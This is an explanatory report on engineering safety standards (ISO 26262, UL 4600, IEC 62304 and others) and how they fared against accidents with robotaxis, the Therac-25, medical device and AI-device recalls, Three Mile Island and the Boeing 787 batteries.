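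On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It discarded her earlier positions with each change, although it needed them to predict her path. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing. When it finally registered an emergency, it delayed braking for a second because Uber wanted to avoid stops for false alarms. The employee who was supposed to take over was watching a phone.

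None of this was a malfunction as ISO 26262 defines the term. ISO 21448 covers such cases, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers classify driving situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, then try to make the known hazards safe and find the unknown ones. Work on the standard had begun before Herzberg's death, so the drafters had already noticed the gap. A preliminary version, mainly for driver assistance, appeared in January 2019, and the full standard followed in June 2022.

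### A standard for cars without drivers

Controllability in ISO 26262 depends largely on a driver, which a robotaxi lacks. UL, a US safety organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, published UL 4600 for driverless vehicles in April 2020, when very few of them carried passengers. Its drafters, like those of MISRA C, had few accidents to learn from.

Under UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), a company writes a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard gives the company long lists of prompts to consider. Its scope is much wider than ISO 26262's. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* notes that the safety case covers infrastructure and company processes as well as the vehicle. The Robot Report lists incident response, communications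 and maintenance among the topics of the standard's sections.

This breadth leaves UL 4600 with few firm limits. UL states that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the drafting, told Mobility Engineering for *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. An independent assessor has to check the safety case, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessor need not come from outside the company. The standard is also voluntary in the United States.

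UL 4600's prompt lists are so long that almost any accident will resemble something on them. A match is therefore weak evidence that the standard fit the failure, unless the prompt would have led designers to a safeguard.

### A safeguard that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together the events from reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600 and testified against Toyota in the Bookout trial, so he is not a neutral observer, but the timings come from Cruise's own investigation.

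| Time relative to the robotaxi's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2.9 seconds before | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits a woman who has stopped in the road |
| 2.0 seconds before | The robotaxi's software loses steady track of her |
| 0.78 seconds before | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0.25 seconds before | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
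| 1.78 seconds after | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 seconds after | It starts to pull over and drags her about 20 feet |
| 8.8 seconds after | It comes to rest |

The robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. It was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 27 feet per second, when she entered its lane. Braking at 0.9 g, close to the limit on a dry road, it would have stopped in about 13 feet. That left more than 8 feet, or about a third of a second, to begin braking, but the software took about half a second to command braking.

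The car dragged the woman while carrying out a safeguard. When an automated car cannot safely continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after certain collisions, which is reasonable after a minor one. Koopman suggests that public anger over stranded robotaxis may have encouraged this choice. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. A camera had the trapped woman's legs in view throughout. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel slip, which triggered a slower mode.

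Cruise's investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the crash fell outside the scope of ISO 26262. ISO 21448 did cover it, but that standard is mainly a method for finding weaknesses, and developers must supply many of the situations to analyze. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical". Koopman objects that developers' opinions of what is realistic should not override a methodical analysis.

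UL 4600 would have required a company to argue that its response to incidents was safe, but it sets no performance threshold for that response. UL had revised the standard's requirements for object tracking in the second edition of March 2022, before the crash. A good safety case might have exposed the weakness, but a company could also have written a poor one that repeated the assumption that pulling over is safe.

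The main UN rule on automated driving, Regulation 157 of 2020, covered lane-keeping systems on roads closed to pedestrians, so it offered no guidance for the Cruise crash. Under a 2022 EU regulation for fully automated vehicles, a vehicle in an accident should aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, and it could return to normal operation only after self-checks or an operator had confirmed that this was safe. That regulation did not apply in California, and the Cruise car was arguably doing what it describes when it dragged the woman.

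The collision itself was an obvious hazard, so "foreseen but safeguard inadequate" is the best verdict. Koopman proposes a simple fix: after a collision, the car should wait briefly for remote staff and should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath. Waiting blocks traffic for longer, but that is a minor drawback after a crash with a person.

The case also shows that incident records can be seriously misleading when a company controls them. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports to NHTSA, although more than 100 people at the company knew about it when meetings with regulators began. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November.

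### When a whole fleet has the same fault

ISO 26262 rates hazards one vehicle at a time, which works poorly for robotaxis that share software and a remote control centre. Suppose each of 100 cars is out of action for one hour in every 1,000. If the cars fail independently, more than two or three will very rarely be stopped at once. If they all depend on one data link that fails at the same rate, all 100 stop together for an hour about every six weeks. The average number of stopped cars is 0.1 in both cases, but 100 cars stopped at once can block traffic across a city.

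Something similar happened on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, China, to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. Between 80 and 100 cars stopped on main roads, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). The site reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud system, which triggered the minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. Other vehicles ran into some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu.

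The explanation is plausible but unofficial. Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) described a limited restart in Wuhan's outer districts. China suspended robotaxi permits for several months and resumed them in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

A milder version had occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights and many cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped in the street. Waymo said its cars could cross junctions with dead signals but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the replies came late. Remote confirmation is a sensible safeguard for a single car, but it fails when the same problem makes hundreds of cars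 request it at once.

Drafters had given shared systems some attention. UL 4600 covers networks and remote support, and a 2020 UN regulation requires manufacturers to control how they test and distribute software updates. But the update rule does not help when a data link fails, and UL 4600's prompt about networks sets no limit on how many cars may stop at once. If the reported cause of the Wuhan incident is correct, the outcome was again "foreseen but safeguard inadequate".

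Shared software can also put the same driving error in every car. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis that might enter closed motorway construction zones at speed, as Dent (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. All of the recalled cars had the fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

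The problem came back. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's motorways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped using motorways nationwide. Its next recall covered 4,488 cars and followed 11 entries into closed lanes (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

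Roadworks are common, and anyone listing hazards for automated driving would include them, but it is hard to make a car recognise every arrangement of cones, signs and barriers. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a similar problem with school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations NHTSA is investigating happened after the update. Recalls work well when a mechanic can replace a faulty part, whereas a software update can reach a whole fleet within days but someone still has to show that it works.

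These incidents show that naming a hazard is much easier than specifying a safeguard that works on real roads. They are not evidence that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and says its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers.

China has now drafted a more specific rule for lost connections. According to 凤凰网科技, the final draft of a compulsory national standard, completed on 16 June 2026, requires an automated car to keep control using its own systems when communications are unstable or remote help fails. Baidu would have to show that its cars can handle a lost connection safely without help from remote staff.

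## Medical devices: approval rules made for hardware and then applied to software

The first broad US rules for medical devices followed many accidents, but practically none of them involved software. In 1969 President Nixon asked Congress for minimum standards, and a committee under Theodore Cooper, who ran the government's heart institute, reviewed ten years of medical literature. According to *The FDA*, a book chapter about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the committee estimated that devices had been involved in 10,000 injuries, 731 of them fatal. Most of the problems involved artificial heart valves, pacemakers and contraceptive devices placed in the womb. According to a 2026 FDA history, concern about one of these contraceptives, the Dalkon Shield, later increased interest in a law. The known dangers were mostly physical, such as a valve that broke or a pacemaker that let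 in body fluid.

The Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010) explains that Congress adopted the committee's idea of three classes of device. Simple products needed only general controls, a middle class had to meet performance standards, and the riskiest devices needed FDA approval based on evidence of safety.

The FDA wrote hardly any of the performance standards, so most medium-risk devices reached the market by clearance under section 510(k). The manufacturer notifies the FDA and shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A cleared device can then serve as the comparison for the next one, so a new product may be many steps removed from the original device. The US Supreme Court observed in 1996 that the process focuses on "equivalence, not safety".

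The main international standard for electrical medical equipment, IEC 601-1 (now IEC 60601-1), appeared in 1977. It addressed electric shock, fire, overheating, moving parts and unwanted radiation. Its central rule is that a device must stay safe when any single protective measure fails. For example, it limits the current that equipment connected directly to the heart may leak into the patient to 10 millionths of an ampere, or 50 millionths if one part has failed. The rule suits parts that break one at a time, but a software fault is in every copy from the start and can disable several protections at once. A supplement for programmable devices followed in 1996.

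### The Therac-25's fault tree

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Hospitals installed 11, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

The machine produced two kinds of beam. For shallow tumours, magnets spread a weak beam of electrons over the treatment area. For deeper ones, a beam about 100 times as strong hit a metal target, which turned it into X-rays. A filter evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The basic danger was that the strong beam might come on without the target and filter in its path.

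An earlier model, the Therac-20, used independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. Interlocks block operation while something is in an unsafe state. AECL left many of these safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, reusing code from older machines.

In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree. This method starts from an accident and works backwards through its possible causes. Where any one of several unlikely causes would be enough, the probability of the accident is roughly their sum:

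P(accident) ≈ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If the analysts leave out the largest term, the total will be far too low, however carefully they estimate the others. AECL made three assumptions about the computer:

- Testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis would not include any that remained.
- Software does not wear out.
- Computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as electrical noise.

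AECL's 1983 fault tree for the Therac-25 correctly assumed that software does not wear out, but it also excluded any programming errors left after testing, and such errors caused at least three of the six overdoses. The tree did include "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and "Computer selects wrong mode", with 4 × 10⁻⁹, but AECL justified neither number.

If each of the 11 machines gave 10,000 treatments a year for four years, which is a generous estimate, they gave 440,000 in total. If the second figure was the chance of an error per treatment, AECL should have expected 440,000 × 4 × 10⁻⁹, or about 0.002, errors of this kind. In at least three cases, the software turned on the beam with the turntable in the wrong position for it.

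### How the overdoses happened

Two of the overdoses occurred at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the fault from AECL's own description:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, filled in the remaining fields and reached the bottom of the screen. The software recorded that data entry was complete.
2. It loaded the settings for the strong beam and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
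3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, typed "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds.
4. One part of the program read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. The part that set the beam looked for changes only at the start of the eight seconds, so it kept the X-ray settings.
5. The screen displayed "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

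The beam overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose. In March they showed 6 units when the operator had asked for 202, and the screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Since the machine often stopped for harmless reasons, the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. He died five months later, and the April patient died within three weeks.

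Only a fast typist could trigger the fault. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, needed practice to reproduce it, and AECL's engineer could not do so until Hager explained that speed was essential.

A different fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass through a setup routine, but the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes, while the turntable was in a position meant only for lining up the patient with a light. The patient received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

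Testing was unlikely to reveal this fault. Pressing the button at a random moment had a 1 in 256 chance of triggering it, so testers would have needed 766 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − (255/256)⁷⁶⁶ ≈ 0.95). AECL's quality manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant hours of use.

The Therac-20's software had the same editing fault as the Therac-25's, but the Therac-20 also had the protective hardware that the Therac-25 lacked. A University of Chicago physicist traced the fault after noticing that fuses blew whenever new students used the machine. The students edited their entries in unusual ways, but the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, and nobody was hurt.

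AECL's analysts had considered the hazard, since their fault tree includes both the wrong mode and the wrong energy, but they had deliberately excluded programming errors as a cause. The overdoses therefore fall under "left out of scope".

For approval, the FDA had required only a notification that the Therac-25 was equivalent to products already on sale. The machine gave the same kinds of treatment as older ones, but it lacked many of the interlocks that had made them safe.

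AECL also misread the early warnings. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It then claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Yakima had an earlier overdose that December, and its physicist later wrote that this figure was why the staff had not suspected the machine. In November, Canadian regulators had asked AECL to add an independent check on the turntable and to make the machine stop completely after a dose fault. AECL had done neither by the time of the Texas overdoses.

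The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and rejected several repair plans as incomplete. The final plan, from July 1987, added a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls any hardware backups that remain.

### Standards written for software

ISO 14971, published in 2000, sets out how device manufacturers should manage risk. They list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare the result with limits they set themselves. To reduce a risk, they should first try a safer design, then protective features such as interlocks, and only then warnings. After the product goes on sale, they have to collect reports and revise the analysis. The analysis depends on the initial list of hazards, and similar lists made by hospital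 teams missed about four in ten of the incidents used to check them.

IEC 62304, from 2006, covers how manufacturers develop and maintain medical device software. It puts software in class A if a failure could not injure anyone, B if it could cause a minor injury and C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. The original edition required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of software failure when choosing the class. AECL had in effect assumed 0% for programming errors in its fault tree. Manufacturers could move software down one class if a hardware safeguard reduced the risk enough, so they had a commercial reason to keep interlocks.

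In the United States, manufacturers have had to validate device software since June 1997, which means showing with evidence that it meets users' needs. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) explains how. One of its main points is that a small change can affect the whole system, so developers should test more than the part they changed. The guidance is not binding, and a newer FDA document has replaced its section on software used in manufacturing. Since February 2026, the underlying US rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality standard.

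### What the recall records show

A recall can mean anything from a warning letter or a software update to removing a device from use. Three analyses of FDA records cover most of the period from 1983 to 2011. *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (Wallace and Kuhn, 2001) examines software recalls from 1983 to 1997. The FDA's 2002 guidance includes a count for 1992 to 1998, and Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) studied 2006 to 2011.

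| Period | Source | All device recalls | Due to software | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1983–1991 | Wallace and Kuhn | 2,792 | 165 | 6% |
| 1992–1998 | FDA | 3,140 | 242 | 8% |
| 2006–2011 | Alemzadeh and colleagues | 5,294 | 778 | 15% |

Software's share of recalls more than doubled, but this is weak evidence against the standards, because many more devices contained software by the end of the period. The methods also differ. Alemzadeh and colleagues merged 13,413 records into 5,294 recalls, searched them for 461 computer-related keywords and read the 4,200 that matched. The trend has continued, however, and by 2018 software had been the leading cause of recalls for 11 quarters in a row, according to MedTech Intelligence.

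According to the FDA's guidance, 192 of the 242 software recalls (79%) came from faults that manufacturers introduced when they changed the software after its first release. But the 1976 law concentrated on review before sale. A manufacturer needs a new clearance only for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and it usually decides for itself whether a change meets that test.

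Wallace and Kuhn's result is compatible with the FDA's, even though they attribute only 6% of faults to the impact of changes. They sorted faults by type, while the FDA recorded when each fault had entered the product. For example, Wallace and Kuhn classed an incorrect change to a counting routine as a calculation error.

The 79% figure comes from the years before the guidance, mostly before the 1997 rule. Alemzadeh and colleagues did not record when faults arose, so their study can't show whether the share has fallen. They did find that manufacturers dealt with 80% of software recalls by issuing an update, which is itself a change after release.

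Wallace and Kuhn had enough information to classify 342 of the 383 recalls they studied. Logic errors accounted for 43% and calculation errors for 24%. None of the failures had killed or seriously injured anyone, so the Therac-25 accidents cannot be among them, and the results may not apply to the worst accidents.

Wallace and Kuhn also asked how much testing would have exposed the faults. Only 109 reports gave enough detail, and in 106 of these a single condition or a combination of two was enough to trigger the failure. One ventilator could fail when its altitude was set to zero and its flow rate was low. A device with 20 settings of 10 values each has 10²⁰ possible combinations, but only 190 × 100 = 19,000 pairs of values. Each test covers 190 pairs, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests, and they cite a method that needs 180. This is encouraging for ordinary faults, but testing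 pairs of settings would probably have missed both Therac-25 faults, which depended on timing.

The later data include more serious cases. The FDA puts a recall in class I when a device could well cause serious harm or death, and Alemzadeh and colleagues found 42 computer-related recalls in that class. Software caused 14 of them, and the rest came from circuits, batteries, sensors and less clearly described faults. Hardware faults also led to the recall of more devices than software faults did. Hardware therefore deserved the attention it got in the older rules, even in computerised devices.

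Alemzadeh and colleagues write that many of the recalled devices had either been designed without attention to the hazard or had a safety mechanism that did not work properly. They don't give a count for each group, so the recalls cannot be divided into hazards that were not foreseen and hazards that were foreseen but inadequately guarded against. In one case, a short circuit could make an X-ray table move uncontrollably, and disconnecting the power did not stop it because the table automatically switched to its backup battery.

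All these figures depend on someone noticing and reporting a fault. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the FDA heard of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. A 1990 law was the first to require hospitals to report device accidents.

### Hacking as a missing hazard

Early device rules covered part failures and user mistakes but not deliberate harm, even though by the early 2000s doctors could adjust many implants by radio.

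In 2008 a team of US researchers that included Kevin Fu and Tadayoshi Kohno showed that an implantable defibrillator, which shocks the heart back into rhythm, could be sent unauthorised commands by radio. They recorded the signals between a defibrillator and the equipment doctors use to program it, then imitated them with a software-controlled radio. They could read patient data, switch off treatment and trigger a shock of the kind that can cause a fatal heart rhythm. The defibrillator was on a laboratory bench a few centimetres from the radio, and no patient was involved.

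The FDA had issued brief advice in 2005 about security patches for off-the-shelf software. Its first general guidance on security for new devices came in October 2014, six years after the demonstration. This non-binding guidance recommended that manufacturers identify threats, limit who can control a device and explain their choices when applying for approval.

The first large recall of an implant over security followed in August 2017 and covered about 465,000 US pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought. A nearby attacker could have changed the pacing or drained the battery. The weaknesses had become public when the security firm MedSec took them to an investor, Muddy Waters, which bet that St. Jude's share price would fall.

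Patients could keep their pacemakers but had to visit a clinic for a three-minute update. The manufacturer estimated from earlier updates that a pacemaker had a 0.023% chance of losing its settings and a 0.003% chance of no longer working. If every patient had accepted, about 107 pacemakers would have lost their settings and 14 would have stopped working. Nobody knew of any attack, so doctors had to weigh the small, measured risk of the update against a risk of attack that they couldn't estimate.

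There is no known confirmed case of someone harming a patient by hacking an implant. Ordinary malware has been a bigger problem in practice. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 affected about 1,200 pieces of diagnostic equipment in England's health service, according to the UK's National Audit Office. Such infections rarely appear in the device records. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite a study that counted 142 infections of medical devices between 2009 and 2011, none of which appeared in the FDA's database of adverse events. Their own search of that database found three, plus one recall.

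For devices designed before 2014, hacking falls in the "left out of scope" category. Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of connected devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses and a list of the software components they use.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

By 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 devices that use AI, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). Nearly all came through the 510(k) pathway, under which the FDA can clear an AI product because it resembles an earlier one, even if the earlier one also had little testing on patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found reports of a clinical performance study for only about half of such devices. Most of these studies used existing patient data, and only 2% were randomised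 trials.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had been recalled a total of 182 times. The manufacturers attributed 109 of these recalls to errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

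Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Those from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too early. Larger sales could also explain the result, because a fault is more likely to be noticed when thousands of hospitals use a product.

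A newer study gives weaker support for the effect of clinical evidence. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 were recalled:

| Clinical study of performance | Devices | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

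These raw figures show a threefold difference, but much of it disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features. Devices with missing information were then recalled at 1.39 times the rate of those with a study, with a 95% interval (0.84 to 3.52) that includes no difference. Ren and colleagues still counted this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the rate was higher. The evidence was clearer that products combining software with hardware had a higher recall rate than software alone, at 4.45 times the rate (1.92 to 10.66).

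The recalled devices often had reports of problems with how people used them. Such reports are useful for monitoring, but they cannot predict failures at the time of approval, and some may have described the same fault that led to the recall.

Neither study provides much evidence on whether the approval route predicted which devices failed, because too few devices came through routes other than 510(k) for a comparison. Alemzadeh and colleagues noted that most class I computer-related recalls involved heart and general hospital devices, almost all cleared through 510(k). But most devices on the market come through that route, so 510(k) devices would make up most recalls even if they were no riskier than others.

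The closest available test of these rules compares recalls of AI devices by who was allowed to review them. The FDA lets accredited outside reviewers assess some lower-risk devices, but it must review high-risk and wholly new types itself. In Ren and colleagues' data, 5.5% of the devices eligible for outside review were recalled, compared with 4.1% of the rest. After adjustment, the difference reversed, and ineligible devices had 1.67 times the recall rate of eligible ones (0.86 to 5.05). The approval category was therefore a poor predictor of which AI devices would be recalled, and the amount of clinical evidence was probably a better one.

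In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a July 2026 model for predicting recalls, the number of patients in a device's clinical trials influenced predictions more than any other feature. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' result but does not independently confirm it, because the model was built on their data.

Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a plan to the FDA that describes the changes it expects to make to its software after release and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new clearance. This suits AI models, which developers may want to retrain often, but it leaves the manufacturer to judge whether each new version passes the tests. Recall studies may miss some of the resulting faults. Lee and colleagues, for example, could not count software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls.

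## Reactors and aircraft: safety estimates that can be checked against events

Makers of medical devices set their own limits on acceptable risk. Rules for nuclear reactors and airliners have relied more on specified accidents and numerical targets, which later events can contradict.

### The small leak at Three Mile Island

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it still needs cooling water. In the early 1970s, US regulators worried mainly about losing that water through a sudden break in the largest pipe. A 1974 rule required emergency cooling that would keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) after such a break. The rule also covered smaller breaks, but engineers generally assumed that a plant able to survive the largest break could survive a smaller one.

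The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) soon provided evidence that small leaks deserved more attention. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years tracing how reactor fuel might melt. The team estimated the chance of a large pipe break at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a break half an inch to two inches across at about 1 in 1,000. In the type of reactor later used at Three Mile Island, small leaks contributed more to the risk of melting than large ones.

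Rasmussen's team estimated the total chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Commercial reactors of the types studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. If the yearly chance of melting is p, the probability of that record is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 1 in 67. The record was compatible with a risk about 300 times higher than the team's estimate, so the estimate also had to rely on fault trees and estimated failure rates. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

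The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began two months later, on 28 March 1979:

1. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically.
2. The pressure fell again, but the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.
3. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.
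4. Emergency pumps started automatically. Steam forming in the reactor had pushed water up into a tank whose level the operators were watching, so they thought the reactor held too much water and cut the pumps back.
5. The leak continued for more than two hours, until someone closed a second valve behind the first.

By then the top of the fuel was out of the water, and about half the core eventually melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

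A similar valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the leak in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that built both reactors then urged it to warn its customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) criticised the NRC for concentrating on large breaks. A large break develops so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it, so preparing for one did little to prepare operators for a small break, which leaves them time to help or make matters worse. The plant's written procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that cooling water would keep escaping until operators closed a second valve.

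The commission also objected to how the NRC used its rules. It found the agency so preoccupied with licensing plants that it did not put overall safety first. If a problem affected many plants, the NRC labelled it "generic" and could then license an individual plant without solving it. The commission doubted that more regulations alone would help, and called for better operator training and a change of attitude in the industry and the NRC.

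This accident best fits "foreseen but safeguard inadequate". The emergency pumps could have kept the fuel covered, but they were of little use without instruments and training that helped operators recognise a small leak.

The accident is weaker evidence about Rasmussen's numbers. His team estimated one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years. US reactors had run for just over 400 reactor-years by March 1979, so the estimate implied 0.02 melted cores by then, or 0.1 at the top of its stated margin of error. One melted core is a surprise on those figures, but a single event cannot show how far off they were. US reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years without another, though the changes made after 1979 probably helped. The estimate implies a total of 0.25 melted cores over that time. The ranking of small leaks above large ones, which was what regulators most needed, held up better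 than the probabilities.

### The Boeing 787's batteries

In 2004 Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, that it planned to use large lithium-ion batteries in the 787. No large airliner had carried permanently installed, rechargeable batteries of this kind. The existing battery rules dated from 1965, with additions from the late 1970s that followed fires in nickel-cadmium batteries. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) therefore set nine extra requirements. In brief, Boeing had to:

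1. keep cells at a safe temperature and pressure during charging, discharging and all but extremely rare failures of the charger or monitoring system
2. design the batteries so that heat or pressure could not build up in a self-sustaining, uncontrolled way
3. prevent dangerous accumulations of explosive or toxic gas
4. meet the existing fire rules for flammable fluids
5. stop escaping fluids or gases from seriously damaging the aircraft
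6. protect the structure and essential systems from the greatest heat that a short circuit in the battery or a single cell could produce
7. control charging automatically and disconnect the charger if the battery overheated or failed
8. warn the crew when a battery needed for safe flight was too low
9. provide maintenance instructions, including for stored spares.

The second and sixth conditions cover what later went wrong. But the FAA's explanation of the conditions focused on overcharging, over-discharging and flammable ingredients, the problems that phone and electric-car makers had reported. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) notes that the FAA had already applied the same conditions to the Airbus A380's emergency-light batteries, which had a different layout and capacity. A pilots' union asked the FAA to require a way for the crew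 to put out a battery fire. The FAA replied that it intended the conditions to prevent such fires, and left them unchanged.

Aviation engineers require more severe failures to be rarer. A "major" failure should occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one less than once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one less than once in a billion. Boeing classed a battery that released smoke as hazardous and one that caught fire as catastrophic. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing predicted that a cell would vent, meaning burst open and release its contents, about once in 10 million flight hours.

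On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later another failed in an All Nippon Airways 787 climbing over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. Nobody died. The world's 787s had flown less than 52,000 hours by then, so the comparison is:

expected events = 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

observed ÷ expected = 2 ÷ 0.0052 ≈ 385

If the prediction had been right and failures were independent, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 0.0052² ÷ 2, or 1 in 74,000. Each 787 carries two of these batteries, but even if Boeing's figure applied to each one separately, the failure rate was more than 190 times the prediction.

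The prediction rested on about 14,000 industrial cells from the same manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. With no failures in T hours, the usual upper limit on the failure rate is −ln(1 − C) ÷ T, where C is the chosen confidence level. The Japanese investigators found that GS Yuasa had used 60%, which gives 0.92 ÷ T. If all 14,000 cells ran continuously for a year, T would be 123 million hours. The limit for a battery of eight cells would then be

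8 × 0.92 ÷ 123,000,000 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

or about one failure in 17 million hours. (This illustration leaves out an adjustment for cell size.) Using 95% confidence would have made the limit only about three times higher, so the low confidence level explains little of the error. The more serious weakness was the assumption that cells on an aircraft would fail as rarely as cells in industrial use. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the two environments or of how hard each application worked the cells.

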